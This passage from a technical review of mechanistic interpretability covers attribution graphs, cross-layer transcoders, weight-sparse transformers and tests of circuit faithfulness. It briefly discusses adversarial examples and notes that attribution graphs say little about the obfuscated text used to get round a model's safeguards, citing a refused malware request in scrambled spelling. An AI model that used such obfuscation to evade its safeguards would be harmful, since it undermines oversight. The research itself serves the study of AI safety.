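*w*ᵢ · (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)

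where *w*ᵢ is the direction of the class that the input supports. If all the directions were at right angles, only the inputs for the two competing classes would change. In the pentagon, the best attack to replace class 1 with class 2 changes inputs 1 to 5 in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to inputs 3 and 5, which support neither class.

For example, the input (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) belongs to class 1. Changing it to (0.81, 0.39, 0.44, 0.30, 0.16) gives class 2 the highest score, about 0.40 compared with 0.38 for class 1, although the first value is still by far the largest.

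Stevinson and colleagues used a standard search method to find attacks on their trained networks. The attacks closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The more similarly two networks' features were arranged, the better attacks transferred between them, with success rates rising from 5 to 98 per cent. Attacks on image classifiers with an added bottleneck also showed the predicted structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

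Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Networks without this training had about twice as much interference between features on average.

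The relationship had exceptions. Vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. So the arrangement of the features seems to matter, as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in the image classifier ResNet18, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there. They had only indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which could mean that those versions use less superposition.

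These results make it risky to ignore interference when judging whether someone can attack a model. They don't show whether ignoring it is also risky for alignment, because the experiments used toy networks and image classifiers and did not test whether interference can make a language model pursue an unintended goal. Olah, Turner and Conerly would like to separate the useful weights from the interference without discarding either, so that researchers could study the useful weights alone and include the interference when it is relevant.

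## Connections measured on a single prompt

A large weight has no effect on a prompt where its source feature is inactive, so researchers may be able to avoid interference weights by explaining one prediction at a time and ignoring every feature that took no part in it. When Ameisen and colleagues sampled connections from their 18-layer research model, they found that a significant share of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They therefore worked mainly with attribution graphs, which show how the active features contributed to one predicted token on one prompt.

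### Building an attribution graph

The procedure has five steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record every attention share and normalization divisor, and hold these numbers fixed.
3. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This constant is an error node.
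4. Calculate the edges between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least.

After the third step, the substitute reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error nodes correct whatever it gets wrong. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace where their contents came from.

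With attention and normalization fixed, each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a sum of weights:

edge = *a* × (*V* + *A*₁*w*₁ + *A*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here *a* is the source's activation and *V* is its virtual weight to the target through the residual stream, which is zero if the two are at different tokens. Each remaining term is a path through attention. *A* is the share of attention along that path and *w* is the weight through the heads' value and output matrices. In an invented example, a target feature at the last token has three possible sources and an error node:

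| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Through attention | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, same token | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 | 1.4 |
| B, earlier token | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.2 |
| C, same token | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Error node | | | | 0.4 |

The edges add up to 3.0, which is the target's input before its threshold. Source C has by far the largest weight but contributes nothing, so it does not appear in the graph.

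However, the edges hold only for this prompt. If the last token gave B's token a share of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the edge from B would fall from 1.2 to 0.15, even though no weight had changed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues divide each edge's absolute value by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output.

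They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236. Because the method ignores the signs of contributions, two large ones that cancel each other both count as influential.

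The researchers then group similar features by hand. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they become one group because only the word's first letter matters here. In the simplified diagram, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to a feature group for saying the word's first letter, and these groups support "say DAG". None of the automatic grouping methods the researchers tried was sufficient, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

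### Edges from ablation and patching

Researchers can also find connections by ablation or by patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation from another prompt. In both cases, they measure what changes later in the model.

These measurements can differ greatly from attributions. Suppose the target in the example has a threshold of 2. Its input of 3.0 is above the threshold, so its activation is 3.0. Removing source A reduces the input to 1.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0. The measured effect is 3.0, although the edge is only 1.4. Removing B instead leaves 1.8, so its effect is also 3.0. Ablation shows that the target depends on both sources, which the attribution doesn't. But the two effects add up to 6.0, twice the target's activation, so they don't divide up its input as the attribution does.

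Ablation also takes more computation. Removing features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs. Estimates based on gradients are faster but less accurate. If attention and normalization are held fixed, though, a single backward pass gives all the edges into a target exactly.

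As these methods spread, "circuit" took on the looser sense described earlier. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) defines a circuit as any subgraph of a model's computation with a distinct function, so a diagram of attention heads found by patching and an attribution graph both qualify. Ameisen and colleagues still see the ideal as interpretable units joined by interpretable edges that hold for every input, but acknowledge that their graphs fall short of it.

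### How much the features explain

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines them, the completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

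The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node on a five-step path gets 10 per cent of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores after pruning:

| Dictionary of 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
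|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

This is a single example, but switching to cross-layer transcoders also brought the largest methodological improvement in their averages over 260 prompts. Part of the advantage probably comes from shorter paths, which give errors fewer chances to accumulate. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

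Later work has produced similar figures on open models. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues worked with a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and compared ways of limiting how many features are active. The usual method penalizes active features during training. A simple alternative allows a fixed number in each layer. Their own method fixes only the total for each token and lets the layers compete for it:

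| Limit on active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Fixed total | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

A higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate transcoder. The penalty method reconstructed the MLP outputs worst but came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes that avoid error nodes.

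Without error nodes, the results depend heavily on the test. The 50 per cent agreement for the 18-layer model came from prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions, whereas *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a small Qwen3 model on prompts from the study's own tasks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing a vision transformer's late MLP layers changed accuracy little, while replacing all of its MLP layers for every image patch caused clear damage.

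### Testing the graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so researchers check it by changing features in the original model. Hanna and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2 2B to repeat a well-known example from Anthropic's work on another model. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma answers "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state. A similar prompt about Oakland activated features for California.

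The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44 per cent, to "Sacramento", at 30 per cent. This result supports the intermediate step, but such extreme settings are weak evidence of how strongly the features normally act. The result is also only partly independent, because two of the four researchers had worked on the original method.

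Ameisen and colleagues likewise often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, when setting them to zero should have been enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also point out that these experiments are almost bound to confirm a direct edge. If feature A writes along the direction that feature B reads, changing A must change B as long as attention stays fixed. The real test is whether the later effects also occur, such as B changing a third feature, C, and C changing the output.

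Two broader tests gave mixed results. In the first, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the measured and predicted effects were in the same order. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect each other, but the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

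In the second, they made the same change to the original model and the substitute and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The changes diverged much more in size than in direction, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization caused this, because in the original model the divisor would adjust to the change.

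### What the graphs leave out

Fixing attention hides some mechanisms entirely. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Aunt Sally prompt described earlier, the graph shows edges from "Sally" features at the earlier name to "say Sally" features and the output. The interesting step, matching the two "Aunt" tokens, appears only as a recorded attention share.

The loss can be more serious, as it was for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model chose option B, 1945, but the graph traced this answer only to features active after the letter B, not to anything about the war. Further experiments revealed "correct answer" features that the model depended on, though the researchers could only guess at the full mechanism. Interventions that also hold attention fixed cannot reveal such gaps. Kamath and colleagues later added their explanations of attention scores to attribution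 graphs, which addresses this problem but requires examining pairs of features.

A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features that help explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including features active on either prompt. This works only if someone can think of the right comparison. The researchers suggest searching instead for features that become active after a single ablation, but this would also need many experiments.

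In other cases, error nodes dominate the graph. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of this kind. Attempts to get round a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so the graphs may be least informative for the prompts that safety researchers most need to analyze.

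### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A graph with no error nodes could still be wrong, because a transcoder might reproduce an MLP layer's outputs by a different method from the one the layer uses. The informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case where this happens.

The original model takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons for each number, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), so the numbers never affect one another. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns the same solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a single feature that detects this entire input and outputs the entire answer.

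Sparsity explains why. The correct method needs three active features on the repeated input, and the memorized answer needs one. In simplified form, the new feature computes

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

and writes *f* to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), *f* is 1 and the output is correct. An attribution graph would show each output depending equally on all three inputs, whereas in the model each depends only on its own. The difference becomes visible if the first input changes to 0.9. The model returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature on its own gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

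Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the repeated input, the first three rows and columns of the model's Jacobian have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while those of the memorizing feature's Jacobian are all 1s. Penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians removed the feature in the toy model but left the remaining features slightly distorted.

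The penalty may not work as well on a language model. A transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because superposition adds small entries that serve no purpose. Even without the penalty, each transcoder layer has to match the original model's activations at that point, which limits how far the methods can diverge.

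### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer transcoders have less of this protection, because one feature can write to many layers. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a transcoder could represent this with a feature for A that writes both B and C. Critics argue that training favours this shortcut, because a separate feature for the second step adds to the sparsity penalty, while another write vector on an already active feature adds little. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's write vectors joined together, so four vectors of length 1, each written to a different layer, have a joint length of √4 = 2, not 4.

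Researchers tested the argument on a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer detects the differences with neurons such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1). The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it responds only when both pairs differ. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four combinations that give "true". Separate transcoders for each layer kept the two steps. A replacement score would not reveal the problem, since the shortcut leaves no errors.

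A different mechanism can lead to wrong predictions about new inputs here, so the difference matters even if such errors are the only reason to care about it. A lookup feature such as ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) is correct on all 16 allowed inputs. But for *a* = 2, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the original network outputs 1 and four lookup features of this kind output 0.

The evidence from real models is less clear. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, the two kinds led to different explanations of how the model completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering against these features changed the prediction to "selling",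 and in an invented licence it shifted the output towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested simple memorization. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer explanation could be right.

Zhuo and colleagues cite the same argument to explain part of their results. Their transcoder used an average of 13.8 features in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and 0.9 in the last of 36 layers. An equal division would have given each layer 10. But activity peaked in layer 16, so the features were not simply concentrated in the first layers.

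Proposed remedies include penalizing each write vector separately and letting features write only to the next few layers. In one informal trial on Qwen 3, the first remedy hardly changed the distribution of active features across layers. Completely banning features from writing to later layers would bring back the long chains of repeated features that cross-layer transcoders were meant to remove.

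### Checks against known mechanisms

The best evidence about faithfulness comes from models whose mechanism researchers already know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors better than sparse autoencoders did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 per cent higher. This model is close to an ideal case for a transcoder, though, because the layer already works through a few active units.

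*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers an independent comparison for a model with ordinary training. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. They built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where earlier research had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

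The researchers found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the match was loose. The feature that contributed most to "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of when the war began. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. One of the more influential features promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The researchers had chosen the features from a single prompt, and they suggest that averaging over many prompts might produce a cleaner circuit. The comparison therefore does not show whether the differences come from the transcoder or from explaining one prompt at a time.

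Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a Jacobian test to Gemma 3 4B. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for most of the agreement with the original MLP layers, while the other features matched poorly. Some mismatch is expected if superposition blurs the Jacobian, as Olah suggests. But in the last third of the layers, neuron-like features made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested, so those parts of the graphs have the most support.

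They also built attribution graphs directly from each layer's most active neurons, which avoids the need for a learned substitute. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not than those from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features. In a larger Gemma model, the neuron graphs still contained interpretable neurons related to apology and distress.

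## Training models so that their weights can be read

Some researchers change the training so that the model, or a substitute for it, has fewer or simpler connections. Ranking weights by their effect or explaining one prompt at a time leaves the trained model unchanged. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took this approach of changing the training furthest in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they trained small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero.

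### Holding most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Training begins with an ordinary dense model. After each update, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 and the program keeps half of them, 0.9 and −0.7 remain. The next update still applies to every entry, so a zeroed weight can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of a weight that was kept. The fraction of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches its target.

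This limit discourages superposition. If a model spreads a feature over 50 channels, every neuron that reads the feature accurately needs about 50 weights. A neuron with only a few weights can easily read a feature only if that feature has its own channel. The limit also makes individual channels meaningful. One can rotate the residual stream of an ordinary transformer without changing the model's behaviour, but in this model a rotation would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones.

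Leo Gao contrasts this approach with dictionary methods in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but each feature can still have a nonzero virtual weight to every other. Gao sees weight sparsity as a straightforward way to guarantee few connections and no interference weights, but at "a terrible cost" in training.

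Gao and colleagues added some activation sparsity by keeping only the largest quarter of activations nonzero wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. This helped, but stricter limits worsened the tradeoff between capability and interpretability.

### Finding the circuit for one task

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. The nodes of these circuits are neurons, attention channels (single dimensions of a head's queries, keys or values), and the points where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between them.

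The pruning program learns one number for each node and keeps the node if the number is positive. It minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for every node it keeps. It fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training data instead of setting it to zero. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. The same nodes must work for every prompt in the task, so the circuit is more general than an attribution graph.

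Circuits from sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Matching a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either (" or ('. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

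1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons read the token's embedding. One acts as a quote detector and is positive for both kinds of mark. The other identifies the type and is positive for (" and negative for ('.
2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark. It copies the type to the last position, where a positive value promotes the double closing mark and a negative value promotes the single one.

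The weights show why the circuit needs two neurons. The key must have the same sign for both marks so that the head finds either one, but the value must differ between the two marks.

The constant query is a simplification. When the researchers fixed it at one value across the training distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so the simplification removes a little less than a fifth of the head's contribution.

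The circuit's two neurons, its key and query channel, and its value channel together have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about two other circuits they traced by hand. The main channels of the circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 edges, and those of the circuit that counts brackets have 283. The description of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

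### Predicting failures from a circuit

The bracket circuit led to a prediction about inputs outside the task. In the task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention channel detects open brackets. Its head attends almost equally to every token so far, so it outputs the detector's average over the text. A second head promotes the double closing bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

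Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, and the circuit wrongly classifies it as flat.

The full, unpruned model made this mistake on long nested lists, and its errors followed the activation of the channel that carries the average. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence for the circuit than a low loss after pruning, because the researchers used the circuit to predict correctly how the whole model would behave on new inputs. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

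### Sparsity, size and capability

With the total number of parameters fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the model more capable, because each neuron had fewer connections and there were more possible places to put them. More training data lowered the model's loss but generally made the circuits larger.

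Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. Even in the smaller models, the groups of nodes used for complex tasks often had other functions too. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they were active as well as in whether they were active, so a label such as "inside a list" didn't fully describe them.

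Still, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights seem to be interpretable individually, far more than in a dense control model.

### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Studying a sparse model trained from scratch shows only how that model works. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

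Even if activations translate accurately between the two models at each layer, the models could still respond differently to changes. The training therefore also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. There are 2ᴸ ways to mix two models with *L* layers, but the training covers only hybrids that switch once.

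The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the coupled sparse model, they found a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark. They changed its activation on a double-quoted string to resemble its activation on a single-quoted string, then passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

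These two edits suggest that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but they don't show that the dense model computes those features in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they might not describe what the models were doing.

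The first came from a nonsense task. In the original task, the model completes a sentence such as "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but there should have been no circuit for it.

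For example, suppose four nodes add 3, 2, −4 and −2 to the logit of an answer. Together they add −1, so the model avoids that answer. If pruning removes only the node that adds −4, the other three add a total of 3 and the model chooses that answer. A search over thousands of nodes can find many such combinations, including ones that make a model do something it never learned to do.

Drori's second sign was an attention pattern missing from the pruned circuit for pronouns. In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to find the name, although finding it is an important part of what the head does in the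 original model.

Third, some nodes changed meaning. One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. A label based on such a node's behaviour in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

The fourth sign was a failure on slightly different inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both gave the right pronoun. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender.

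The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on such sentences and 89 per cent when the genders differed, so it must have mostly used the first method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used only the second method and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

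### What the failures imply

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude that weight-sparse training is. Drori's experiments also differ from the original ones in ways that could affect the results. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, though, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. In a comment on the post, a researcher who had run similar experiments reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros.

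Normalization may be part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides it by a smaller number. If the divisor falls from 10 to 1, a contribution of 0.5 to the right answer becomes 0.5 after normalization instead of 0.05, so a few nodes can have an effect that would otherwise take many. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. The new circuits did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the divisors is not a reliable remedy on its own.

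Another commenter suggested a stricter test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary decides which of the others to remove to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation would fail, because the adversary could put back the node that adds −4. The adversary must make the same choice for every input in a batch, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit.

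Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a demanding test in which a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on other text. Their necessity test doesn't show that the pruned model works the same way as the full one, because a node can be necessary in the full model and still play a different role in the pruned one. Drori's results cast most doubt on comparisons of circuit size, including the sixteenfold difference, because those comparisons rely on the same kind of pruning. The quotation and bracket circuits have better support, since the researchers also checked them by hand and the predicted bracket errors occurred in the unpruned model.

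A circuit can also be incomplete because of redundancy. *Sparse Transformer* describes circuits of 20 neurons each for 16 prompts in its own small model. Keeping only the circuit preserved at least 95 per cent of the right token's probability for 14 prompts. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less of its original value for only 11. For some of the other five, neurons outside the circuit supported the same answer.

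### Transcoders with few connections

Another way to get sparse weights is to leave the model unchanged and limit the connections in a substitute for it. In an informal early experiment, a researcher trained sparsely connected dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the MLP layers, and sparse autoencoders represented the output of the attention layers.

Each virtual weight between two features has a mask that is either 1 or 0, and a penalty on the number of 1s encourages training to remove connections. The mask doesn't depend on the input, so two features are either always or never connected. Unlike ERA and TWERA, which score sources by how often they are active together with their target, a mask can keep an inhibitory connection if the reconstruction depends on it. Researchers also don't have to choose a cut-off after training.

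The dictionaries run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, each one reads the original model's activations. In the sparse mode, features receive input only from earlier features, through the masked weights, with no error nodes to correct them. Only the attention shares and normalization divisors still come from the original model. Training uses both modes because dictionaries trained only in the sparse mode might solve the task differently from the original model, a risk of unfaithfulness that other transcoders share.

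More connections made reconstruction more accurate. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features had clear meanings, such as capitalized words after "of", and so did many of their connections. But the researcher doubted that these connections were more informative than the largest weights of an ordinary dictionary, and had not compared them. Clear gains might require fewer than 20 connections per feature.

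Most of the practical problems came from the dictionaries. Many features stopped activating during training, even in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison. Feature splitting also increased the number of connections that each feature needed. Memory use grows with the square of the dictionary size, so the mask between two dictionaries of 10,000 features each has 100 million entries.

### Sparse attention in existing models

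In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) continue training a finished model, but only its attention becomes sparse. An "edge" in their work is a link between two tokens through one head, not a weight between features.

The method adds a gate to every such link. Each gate is 0 (closed) or 1 (open), and the probability that it opens depends on the match between the query and the key. The attention shares still come from softmax. If a head gives three tokens shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, it uses 0.6, 0 and 0. Softmax alone never gives exactly zero, so without the gates a little information would always pass through every link.

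Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the loss on ordinary text stays below a chosen limit. When the model is doing better than the limit, the pressure to close gates increases. When it is doing worse, the pressure eases. The results were:

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Links still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
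| OLMo-7B, 7 billion parameters | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 processed texts of 64 tokens, so an average head used fewer than ten links per text. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

Circuits became smaller too. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90 per cent of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a sequence of letters, but only 9 after the extra training. Across their other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. When they ranked heads over a whole task instead of for each prompt, one GPT-2 circuit had more heads than before the extra training, perhaps because the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts.

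Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer, "small". In the sparse GPT-2, the five heads mentioned earlier accounted for 80 per cent of that connection, compared with more than forty heads without sparse attention. Their keys came from features for "opposite" and "large", and their queries mostly from features for words in brackets or quotation marks. Closed gates contribute nothing, so calculating which heads matter in a graph took minutes instead of hours.

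The method leaves the weights themselves dense, including the query and key matrices and the MLP layers, and identifying the features that drive a link still requires a dictionary. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for GPT-2, because training them for OLMo required too many resources. They also haven't fully explored tasks that need dense or long-range attention, where closing gates might do more harm.

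### Sparse factors for dense weights

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for sparse connections in the weights of an existing dense model. They approximate a weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two sparse matrices, with a set of intermediate units between them. Each unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs. A singular value decomposition of a 768 by 768 matrix also gives intermediate units, but each typically has 1,536 connections, one for every input and output.

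The sparse product can't match *W* for every possible input, so the method concentrates on directions that occur in the model's real activations. It needed less than 1 per cent of the data that Yan and colleagues used to train transcoders of similar accuracy, and its circuits generally had fewer active connections. The method was applied to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and, with further training to adjust the nonzero values, to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small.

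Even if the units have few connections, those connections may be hard to read, because they lead to a dense model's own neurons and residual dimensions, which may be polysemantic or have no special meaning. Removing weights has a similar limitation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### Bilinear layers

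An older proposal changes the nonlinearity instead of the number of weights. Many modern transformers use gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed that function. The layer then computes

*y* = *P*((*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*))

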